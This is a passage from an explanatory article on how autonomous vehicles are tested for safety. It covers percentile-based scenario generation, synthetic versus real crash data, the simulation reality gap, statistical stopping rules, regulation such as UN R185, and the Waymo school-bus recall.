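A request of 0.9 therefore means a gap shorter than those in 90% of the natural futures. That gap might be 0.5 seconds in one scene and 1.5 seconds in another.

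Liu, Zhou and colleagues made 1,440 requests, using 96 histories, five percentiles from 0.1 to 0.9, and three random variations of each. The program met 1,422 requests (98.75%) to within 0.05. When the generator received the requests but no steering, it met only 25%.

This success rate is high, but the task was limited. The most extreme request was for the most critical tenth of futures, a percentile of 0.9, while a one-in-10,000 event would need 0.9999. The tolerance of 0.05 is also too coarse for the far tail, since any scenario above 0.95 would satisfy a request for 0.9999. In addition, the estimated distribution was off by up to about one percentage point on its critical side. This error matters little at 0.9, but at 0.99 it is as large as the share of futures being requested.

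The data come from motorways only, and most of the experiments use post-encroachment time. Another set of 1,440 requests, for time to collision in car-following, had a success rate of 98.61%, so the method works with more than one measure. Neither measure reflects other kinds of rarity, so a scene with an ordinary gap and a mattress in the road would get an ordinary percentile.

The percentile also shifts once the system under test starts driving. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the recorded ego vehicle with a simple rule-based planner. When they requested 0.9, the median percentile of the planner's encounters was 0.68. When they requested 0.1, it was 0.21. The planner braked hard in 12.9% of scenarios at 0.9, compared with less than 5% at the lower requests. Another car hit it from behind in 14.6% of scenarios at 0.9, and there were no other collisions at that setting. The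 cars that hit it replayed fixed movements and could not brake, so the collisions don't show that the planner was at fault.

Percentiles could in principle supply the weights that corner cases lack. If the estimated distribution is right, each fifth of the scale contains a fifth of natural futures, so a tester can average the results over the five requests. Liu, Zhou and colleagues suggest this, provided that the generated futures resemble natural ones at each level of risk. For their planner, the average gives hard braking in 5.7% of futures, compared with 3.1% when the surrounding cars replayed their real movements. In the replays, the planner braked hard in only 3 of 96 scenes, too few to tell whether the difference is real.

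### Synthetic crashes and real ones

Another check is to compare generated crashes with real autonomous vehicle crashes. *Synthetic vs. Real*, by Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, compares 1,049 synthetic collisions with 282 real ones. The synthetic set, DeepScenario, came from searches for dangerous situations with Apollo driving on simulated San Francisco roads. The real collisions came from reports that companies testing in California filed between April 2018 and June 2023, limited to those in which the vehicle was driving itself.

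| Feature of the collision | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 4.97% | 49.19% |
| Dark, with street lights | 32.62% | 49.57% |
| Rear-end | 63.48% | 41.37% |
| Sideswipe | 17.38% | 34.60% |
| With a pedestrian | 0.36% | 10.11% |

The total variation distance between the two sets is about 0.44 for weather and 0.29 for type of collision. The difference in weather comes mostly from the generator's settings, because DeepScenario used only sunny and rainy weather, in equal proportion.

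However, when Song and colleagues ignored the frequencies and compared individual cases, the sets looked similar. They found 24 distinct cases among the synthetic collisions and 40 among the real ones, and 17 of the 24 synthetic cases exactly matched a real one. But each case is only a combination of five coarse attributes: weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and type of collision. "Rear-end collision on a dry, unobstructed road on a clear day" covers both a gentle bump at a traffic light and a motorway crash. The attributes don't include speeds or positions, so an exact match is weak evidence that the collisions themselves were alike.

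A tester could weight the synthetic collisions to match the real shares. Each collision in rain would get a weight of about 1/10 (4.97/49.19), and each collision with a pedestrian about 1/28. But 3.9% of the real collisions fell outside the main categories, such as those involving bicycles or animals. DeepScenario simulated only vehicles and pedestrians, so it has no collisions of these types to weight.

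The sets may not need to match. A search for weaknesses should find crashes that haven't happened yet, and DeepScenario found collisions with pedestrians in the rain, which the California reports don't contain. The real set is also a doubtful standard, because nobody outside the companies knows where, when and in what weather they tested. San Francisco had some precipitation on 18.6% of days in 2023, while 5% of collisions happened in rain. But a day with one shower counts as a rainy day, and companies may have kept their vehicles off wet roads. Song and colleagues therefore decline to conclude that rain has no effect on crashes.

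### Simulated sensors and real ones

Even with perfect weights, a test can mislead if the simulator doesn't reproduce the situation accurately. In the cut-in example, the simulated cameras might detect the other car slightly earlier than real ones would. If there would have been 60 crashes with real cameras instead of 30, the crash rate would be 12 per million instead of 6. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues call this kind of error false confidence in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026). The opposite error, a failure that occurs only in the simulator, is a false alarm.

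The Michigan crash rate for Autoware covers decisions but not sensing, because the researchers bypassed the perception software and gave Autoware the exact positions of other vehicles. They name the gap between simulation and reality as one of the most significant challenges for their method. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that a simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception, because light, shadows and sensor effects are expensive or difficult to reproduce.

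One way to measure the gap between simulation and reality is to compare the sensor data. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), for example, uses pixel-level and geometric similarity to compare camera images and lidar scans from virtual, mixed-reality and real runs. Another way is to run the same perception software on a real image and its synthetic counterpart and check whether the outputs differ.

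These comparisons may not be enough. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) asked whether the software relies on the same parts of the real and synthetic versions of an image. A steering model might choose the same angle for both, but follow the lane markings in the real image and an odd pattern in the sky in the synthetic one. It would then pass in simulation by relying on a pattern that doesn't exist on the road.

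To find the decisive parts of an image, the researchers looked for a small change to its pixels that shifted the model's output by a set amount, and mapped where the pixels changed. They then compared the maps for the real and synthetic versions of each scene, using ten image generators and three perception models: one for steering, one for marking the drivable area and one for finding lane lines. For all three models, the similarity of the maps was at best weakly and inconsistently related to the similarity of the images' appearance or the model's outputs. The pairs came from a single benchmark with matching camera positions, and this way of mapping evidence is noisy. As a check, the researchers planted a known difference that left the output unchanged, and their method detected it.

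Lambertenghi and colleagues found much the same gap in the wider literature. Of the 235 studies they reviewed, only 61 reported more than one family of measures, such as sensor similarity together with driving behaviour. Even reporting both does not show which differences change a test from pass to fail. A tester who knows how much simulated images differ from real ones therefore can't yet use that figure to correct a crash rate.

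Real recordings also vary with the sensors used, so they aren't a fixed standard. *DriveE2E* (2025) found that vehicle detection got worse between simulated and real data, mainly because of differences in the sensor data. It reports similar gaps between real datasets from vehicles with different sensors. Images from one company's cars may therefore be a poor guide to what another company's cars would record at the same junction.

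### Frequencies that change

The weights remain the hardest part, because the frequencies that matter most have the least data. To estimate a frequency to within 20% at 95% confidence, a tester needs to observe the situation about 96 times. That takes about 960,000 encounters for a cut-in that occurs once in 10,000 encounters, and about 96 million for a situation that occurs once in a million. Each weight requires the probability of a specific situation, but the Good-Turing estimate can give only the total probability of all situations not yet seen.

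Pooling data from many fleets would help only if the frequencies were the same everywhere. San Francisco had precipitation on 18.6% of days in 2023 and San Diego on 11.8%, and two cities in one state can differ at least as much in motorcycles, steep streets or drivers who run red lights. The Michigan simulation matches Michigan crash records, so a tester would have to recalibrate it for Phoenix or London. Frequencies also change over time. By the time a fleet has recorded 96 million encounters, electric scooters may have appeared on streets that had none in the first recordings.

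The vehicle under test also affects how often it encounters each scenario. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that a vehicle can reduce its exposure to cut-ins by not lingering in other drivers' blind spots, and that braking too hard can cause a rear-end crash. In their tests, Autoware followed other cars very cautiously. Other drivers may cut in more often when a vehicle leaves long gaps. If cut-ins rise from one to three in 10,000 encounters and the vehicle handles each one as well as before, its expected crash rate from cut-ins triples.

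A simulation in which other drivers react to the ego vehicle can include some of this effect. But its driver models come from recordings of people reacting to other human drivers, and people may react differently to a robotaxi. Developers can measure that difference only once the vehicle is on the road, and a software update that changes how it drives can make the measurement outdated.

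## Deciding when the testing is enough

Testing critical cases, searching for corner cases and sampling ordinary traffic all draw on the same limited simulators, engineers and time, so a tester has to decide how much of each to do and when to stop.

### Dividing 10,000 runs

Suppose a team can run 10,000 simulations to test the merge function. It uses 3,000 for critical cases, 3,000 to search for corner cases and 4,000 for merges sampled as they occur in traffic.

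For the critical cases, the team picks 100 starting states (ten speeds at each of ten distances from the merge point) and calculates the smallest safe gap for each. It then tests six gaps from each state, five times each. Two are just above the limit, one is just below it, where the vehicle should wait, and three are easier. The team includes the easier gaps because the open autopilots described earlier sometimes failed easier cases after passing harder ones. If the vehicle handles all of them, the team can claim that the vehicle judges gaps well from these states in clear weather. The tests don't measure how often the vehicle will fail on the road.

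The corner-case search varies the light, the weather and the other road users. The team uses some of its 3,000 runs to replay failures and check that the vehicle could have avoided them. The search might find 60 avoidable failures with five causes, giving the engineers five problems to fix. If it finds none, the team knows only that this search found none in that many attempts.

If all 4,000 natural merges pass, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 3/4,000, or 0.075% per merge, with 95% confidence. That bound holds only within the simulator, and it is weak, because a vehicle that merges 20 times a day could still fail about once every 67 days. Spending all 10,000 runs on natural traffic would lower the bound only to 0.03%, and lowering it to one in a million would take 3 million runs.

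Natural traffic also contains few hard merges. If 2% of merges are close to the limit, the 4,000 runs include about 80 hard merges, and no failures in those 80 is still consistent with a failure rate of almost 4% in hard merges. The critical part of the budget includes 1,000 runs just above the limit.

Another 1,000 natural runs would lower the bound from 0.075% to 0.06%, while another 1,000 critical runs would add 33 starting states. These gains have no common unit, so to compare them the team would have to know how often each kind of merge occurs.

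The order of testing also matters. If the search finds a fault after the natural runs are complete, and the engineers repair it, the 4,000 clean runs will have tested an old version of the software. The team should therefore search first, repair what it finds, rerun the critical cases and sample natural traffic last, on the version it intends to release. Rerunning all the critical cases after a repair uses another 3,000 runs of the budget.

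### How companies decide

Companies seem to rely on a mixture of measurements and judgment. *In the Driver's Seat* reports interviews with nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. One practitioner checks results against requirements that the company sets before a test campaign. Two use performance and coverage measures to decide whether to continue. Two said they rely partly on engineering experience when the boundary is unclear. Two said time and resources influence how much they test, so some companies may stop testing partly because they run out of time.

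Two practitioners also described a "data saturation" criterion: whether the company has collected enough driving data and whether the vehicle keeps behaving as expected as the miles accumulate. One of them works with staggered releases, each with a mileage target. The other said it was hard to know how much road data would show that a system is mature. The Good-Turing estimate could partly quantify this, but only in terms of the company's own categories.

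The practitioners had many ways to add scenarios, such as mining road data or generating new combinations with AI. None reported an established method for telling whether the resulting set was comprehensive or realistic enough. They also had no generally effective way to handle failures they couldn't reproduce or to define "safe enough" for the whole vehicle. One practitioner uses a diagram notation that links each safety claim to its evidence, but said the top-level claim remains hard to settle.

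Nine interviews can't show how common any of these practices is. The researchers recruited seven of the interviewees through existing contacts, no interviewee was based in the United States, and nobody checked the accounts against company records. Still, if a reliable test of scenario coverage were in wide use, at least one interviewee would probably have mentioned it.

### A statistical stopping rule

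Zhao and colleagues argue that scenario-based testing lacks a stopping rule because its usual measures don't estimate the remaining risk. Their remedy is to make that risk the quantity that the tests estimate. They define θ as the probability that the vehicle fails in a scenario drawn at random from its operational design domain, with each scenario as likely as it is in real use. If the tester divides the domain into classes, then

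θ = Σ θ_i × Op_i

where θ_i is the failure probability within class i and Op_i is the share of real scenarios that belong to that class. If hard merges are 2% of all merges and the vehicle fails in 1% of them, they add 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 to θ, or 2 failures per 10,000 merges. The tester can stop once the upper bound on θ is below the risk that the assessors have agreed to accept.

The same framework helps in dividing a budget. Suppose that the software contains one fault, which causes a failure in 1 of 10,000 natural scenarios, and that the engineers repair it completely if any test exposes it. The chance that 4,000 natural runs all miss the fault is 0.9999^4000, or about 67%. Now suppose that the tester instead divides the domain into 20 classes and runs 200 tests in each, and that the fault lies in only one class. Within that class, the tests follow natural frequencies. The result depends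 on how common the class is:

| Share of real traffic in the faulty class | Chance that one test in this class exposes the fault | Chance that all 200 miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 13% |
| 5% | 0.2% | 67% |
| 20% | 0.05% | 90% |

Equal division is better than natural sampling when the faulty class makes up less than 1/20 of traffic, because it then gives that class more tests. Above 1/20, it gives the class fewer. A tester who suspects faults in rare conditions should therefore favour targeted tests, and one who suspects them in everyday driving should favour natural sampling. A good search would do better than the table shows, because it doesn't choose tests at random within a class.

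The estimate of θ also has to hold on the road as well as in the simulator. Zhao and colleagues propose a check they call risk estimation fidelity. The tester sets a tolerance ε and a confidence level, then tests whether the failure rates estimated from simulated and real runs differ by no more than ε with that confidence.

In the paper's invented example, ε is 2 percentage points and the confidence level is 95%. A vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The calculated confidence is only 83%, so the simulator fails the check. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises it to 91%. The engineers then improve the simulator and get 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%), which is just enough to pass.

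After that, the tester runs 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator and estimates a simulated rate between 2.7% and 3.0%. Widening this range by the tolerance on both sides puts the real rate between about 0.7% and 5.0%, with 90% confidence. The original 500 road scenarios alone gave a narrower range of 2.1% to 4.7% at the same confidence, so in this example the simulated runs add nothing to the estimate.

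A tolerance of 2 percentage points would also make the merge result much weaker. The 4,000 runs without a failure bound the simulated failure rate at 0.075%, but the bound for the road would be 2.075%. A useful tolerance would have to be far smaller, and showing that the simulator meets it would take many more real merges, which the team was using the simulator to avoid.

Zhao and colleagues present this approach as a proof of concept. It depends on the shares Op_i, which are as hard to estimate as the weights in the previous section. The check also treats missed hazards and false alarms alike, although missed hazards are much worse. For very low failure rates, Zhao and colleagues expect that testers will have to combine tests with other knowledge about the system.

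### An exam of 118 cases

Another way to limit testing is to choose a small, fixed set of cases meant to represent all driving. Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) developed one such method in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*. They start from an American study that recorded about 33 million miles of ordinary people's driving. Their pool contains 55,920 segments of normal driving and 90 crashes, each 15 seconds long and described by 48 numbers, such as the car's lowest speed and its distance from the nearest vehicle.

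The method first uses a neural network to help pick cases that lie far apart, so that they cover the pool, including its extremes. It then weights each case so that the weighted set resembles the whole pool. The researchers set the number of cases at half the square root of the pool's size, which gives 118, regardless of how low a crash rate the tester wants to demonstrate. Of the 118 cases, 77 are among the most unusual 1% of the pool. Together they last about half an hour.

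Weighting the passes and failures then gives a "scaling risk", the vehicle's crash rate divided by the human one. Qian and colleagues illustrate it with two invented results, each with five crashes in the 118 cases. In the first, all five cases have weights below 0.001 and the scaling risk is 0.0001, so the vehicle would crash one ten-thousandth as often as human drivers. In the second, three of the five have weights above 0.02 and the scaling risk is about 13.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.5 to 29.5.

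The contrast shows why a count of failures alone is a poor basis for a decision. But the second score, 13.9, is hard to reconcile with its weights. That score means one crash in roughly 26,000 miles. Three cases with weights above 0.02, however, represent more than 6% of driving, and a vehicle that crashed in 6% of 15-second segments would crash about every four minutes. The discrepancy seems to come from a correction for the extra crashes in the pool, which the formula applies to every failure, including those in ordinary driving. As a check, the researchers scored the human drivers themselves and got 1.18, close to the expected 1. That check couldn't expose this problem because the human drivers' failures were the recorded crashes that the correction is designed for.

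The pool also leaves out single-vehicle crashes, segments with an average speed of 5 mph or less, and segments in which the nearest vehicle is too far away for reliable radar data. The 48 numbers describe only motion and distance, so they can't be used to select for haze or a low sun. The exam could still be useful for comparing driving systems on identical cases, as long as their developers haven't trained them on those cases.

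### What regulators ask for

The new UN regulation on automated driving systems, No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries of the draft on 30 July 2026. The draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027.

The regulation requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the UN vehicle forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and the monitoring of vehicles in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

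*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a post by Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage, quotes the regulation's paragraphs on testing. Manufacturers must explain how their scenarios provide "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and state the method, metrics and targets they used to decide what is reasonable. Assessors then judge the combined coverage of simulation, track and road tests. None of the quoted paragraphs gives a number of scenarios or a minimum percentage. Foretellix adds that miles driven are not evidence, which goes further than the quoted paragraphs, which treat real-world testing as one of three sources of evidence.

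A manufacturer that chooses both the metric and the target has much freedom. The simulated drives that Schallau and colleagues measured would meet a 95% target or fall far short of it, depending on which features the manufacturer counted. The assessor's main task is therefore to judge the metric, because the percentage means little without that judgment.

Official guidance may not narrow this freedom much. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises the European Commission's April 2026 proposal for explaining the paragraph on choosing scenarios. The proposal encourages manufacturers to justify which scenarios they chose and how many. The revised text removed earlier references to statistical methods for assessing sample size. The guidance was still a draft in mid-2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026), and a list on GlobalAutoRegs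 of topics for a second phase of the rules includes evidence generation among the items that need more work.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU. It sets parameters for the relevant traffic scenarios and criteria for judging a manufacturer's test results. As adopted in 2022, it also gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an example of an acceptance criterion. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate through driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 mph. A manufacturer can't tell from this outcome target how many scenarios to run.

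The UN forum has prepared a parallel technical regulation for countries, such as the United States, that don't use its approval system. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road-safety regulator, explains that each country then begins its own process for adopting the regulation and can decide that it is unable to. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, also calls for a safety case, but it sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no required number of miles or scenarios.

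Some legal requirements are easier to turn into tests than others. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) gives examples from the UN regulation on automated lane keeping. The regulation sets a numerical minimum following distance, so testers can check each run against it. The duty to avoid foreseeable and preventable collisions is harder to test because the manufacturer first has to show which collisions those are. The regulation also requires the vehicle to stay stable in its lane so as not to confuse other drivers, but it provides no strict measure for this.

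In one attempt to turn "competent and careful" driving into numbers, expert assessors ride with human drivers and rate their driving, and researchers look for the range of following distances the experts accept. So far this is a proof of concept for following another car on a motorway. Extending it to other manoeuvres and to the driving cultures of different European countries would be a much larger project.

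### Shared scenario databases

Even a manufacturer with a good metric needs enough scenarios to apply it to, and its own fleet may have driven in only a few places. Two EU-funded projects try to solve this by connecting existing scenario databases. SUNRISE developed a "federation layer", a common interface that lets a tester search several databases at once, even though each has its own structure and format. The tester enters an operational design domain and receives matching scenarios from all of them. SYNERGIES extends this with measures of how well the selected scenarios cover the domain and represent real traffic, and with tools that record each search so that others can reconstruct it.

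A shared collection of scenarios should reduce the gaps from recording in a single region. It would also let an authority repeat a manufacturer's selection and ask why certain scenarios are missing. But two databases may describe the same cut-in with different tags, or hold copies of the same common situations, and then the total number of scenarios is higher than the number of distinct ones.

Scenario frequencies are harder to share than the scenarios themselves. Op den Camp and de Gelder propose estimating a vehicle's risk by multiplying, for each scenario, how often it occurs, how likely a crash is, and how much harm the crash would do, then adding up the results. Calculating how often a scenario occurs requires a record of how far the recording vehicles drove, including the uneventful parts. A database built from accident reports has no such record, so it can supply scenarios to test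 but not their frequencies.

### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

A failure in service can show which of these tests was missing. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has extended its stop arm, a folding sign on its side, while children get on or off. In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall of its robotaxi software because the vehicles could drive past such buses. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train the vehicles to stop for school buses.

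School buses run twice a day for most of the year, and stopping for one usually takes no special skill. If a vehicle always ignored the stop arm, a single test written from the traffic code would reveal it, provided that the test oracle checked that rule. An oracle that counted only collisions would pass the vehicle whenever the road happened to be clear.

More likely, the vehicles stopped for some buses and not for others. If they fail at 1 in 100 stopped buses, a tester would need to observe about 300 stopped buses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If a stopped bus appears in 1 of 10,000 natural encounters, observing 300 would take 3 million encounters. Most test programmes could not collect that many before release, though a large fleet could. A tester who staged the scene deliberately would need only 300 runs.

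Critical cases would catch one version of the failure. As with a traffic light that turns yellow, the tester can calculate the last moment at which the vehicle can still stop, and extend the arm just before then. This would expose a vehicle that reacts too slowly, but not one that stops correctly and then drives off while the arm is still out, or one that fails to recognise the arm behind a parked van.

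Those failures call for a search for corner cases involving the school bus. Koopman points out that a vehicle has to stay stopped while the bus's stop arm is extended but disregard the same sign once the arm has folded back. A search could vary the angle of the arm, the lighting, the number of lanes and the side from which the vehicle approaches. But testers first have to add a school bus with a working stop arm to the simulator and the legal rule to the oracle.

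Koopman's definition of an edge case is of limited help in planning such a search. He counts anything under-represented in the training data, however common on the road, and any mistake not caused by broken equipment. This rightly stops a company from excusing a failure as rare, but it identifies many edge cases only after the vehicle has failed, and a tester needs to choose them beforehand.

The unsuccessful training also affects when testing should stop. Koopman suspects that end-to-end learning makes bad behaviour harder to correct because engineers can't easily tell which new examples would change it, though he says the cause is still uncertain. Adding training data is therefore not enough for a company to close a case. It also has to rerun the 300 bus scenarios, with some variations that the engineers did not use for training.

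### What a fleet's crash record adds

By the time a company recalls its vehicles, they may already have driven many miles on public roads. In 2025, Waymo researchers reported that over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January of that year, the company's vehicles had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. The fleet has driven many more miles since.

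Such a record avoids several weaknesses of simulation. The sensors and other drivers are real, and situations occur at their true frequencies, so nobody has to estimate how to weight them. For common kinds of crash in the places where the fleet operates, the record is better evidence than any simulated rate.

A test of 100 million miles gives much weaker evidence about deaths than about injuries. At the 2013 American rates that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths over that distance. If a fleet had 40 injuries, the difference would be far too large to be luck. If it had no deaths, that would show little, because human drivers would also have none about a third of the time (e^−1.09 ≈ 0.34).

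The comparison also depends on where the fleet drives. Feng Guo, who helped develop the 118-case exam, warns in Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* of a potential selection bias, because companies choose safe environments for their first deployments. Benchmarks from the same city correct for some of this, but a record from dry, mapped streets doesn't establish that the fleet is safe in a new city with snow. A new city or a major software update has no record yet, so the company has to return to testing with chosen scenarios.

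A crash record would have been a poor way to discover the school-bus failure, because a robotaxi that drives past a stopped bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash count. It could do so many times before a child stepped out at the wrong moment. The company would also have to count violations, as would anyone using the record to judge whether the testing was enough.

The record also reflects more than the software. Koopman describes current robotaxi services as hybrids, in which remote assistants help when the software has low confidence, for instance about the colour of a traffic light. A good record may depend partly on those people, whom the 10,000 simulated merges leave out, and on the vehicles not all needing help at once. A power cut that darkened every traffic light in a city could overwhelm the assistants, so a company whose fleet has never been through one has to test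 for it separately.
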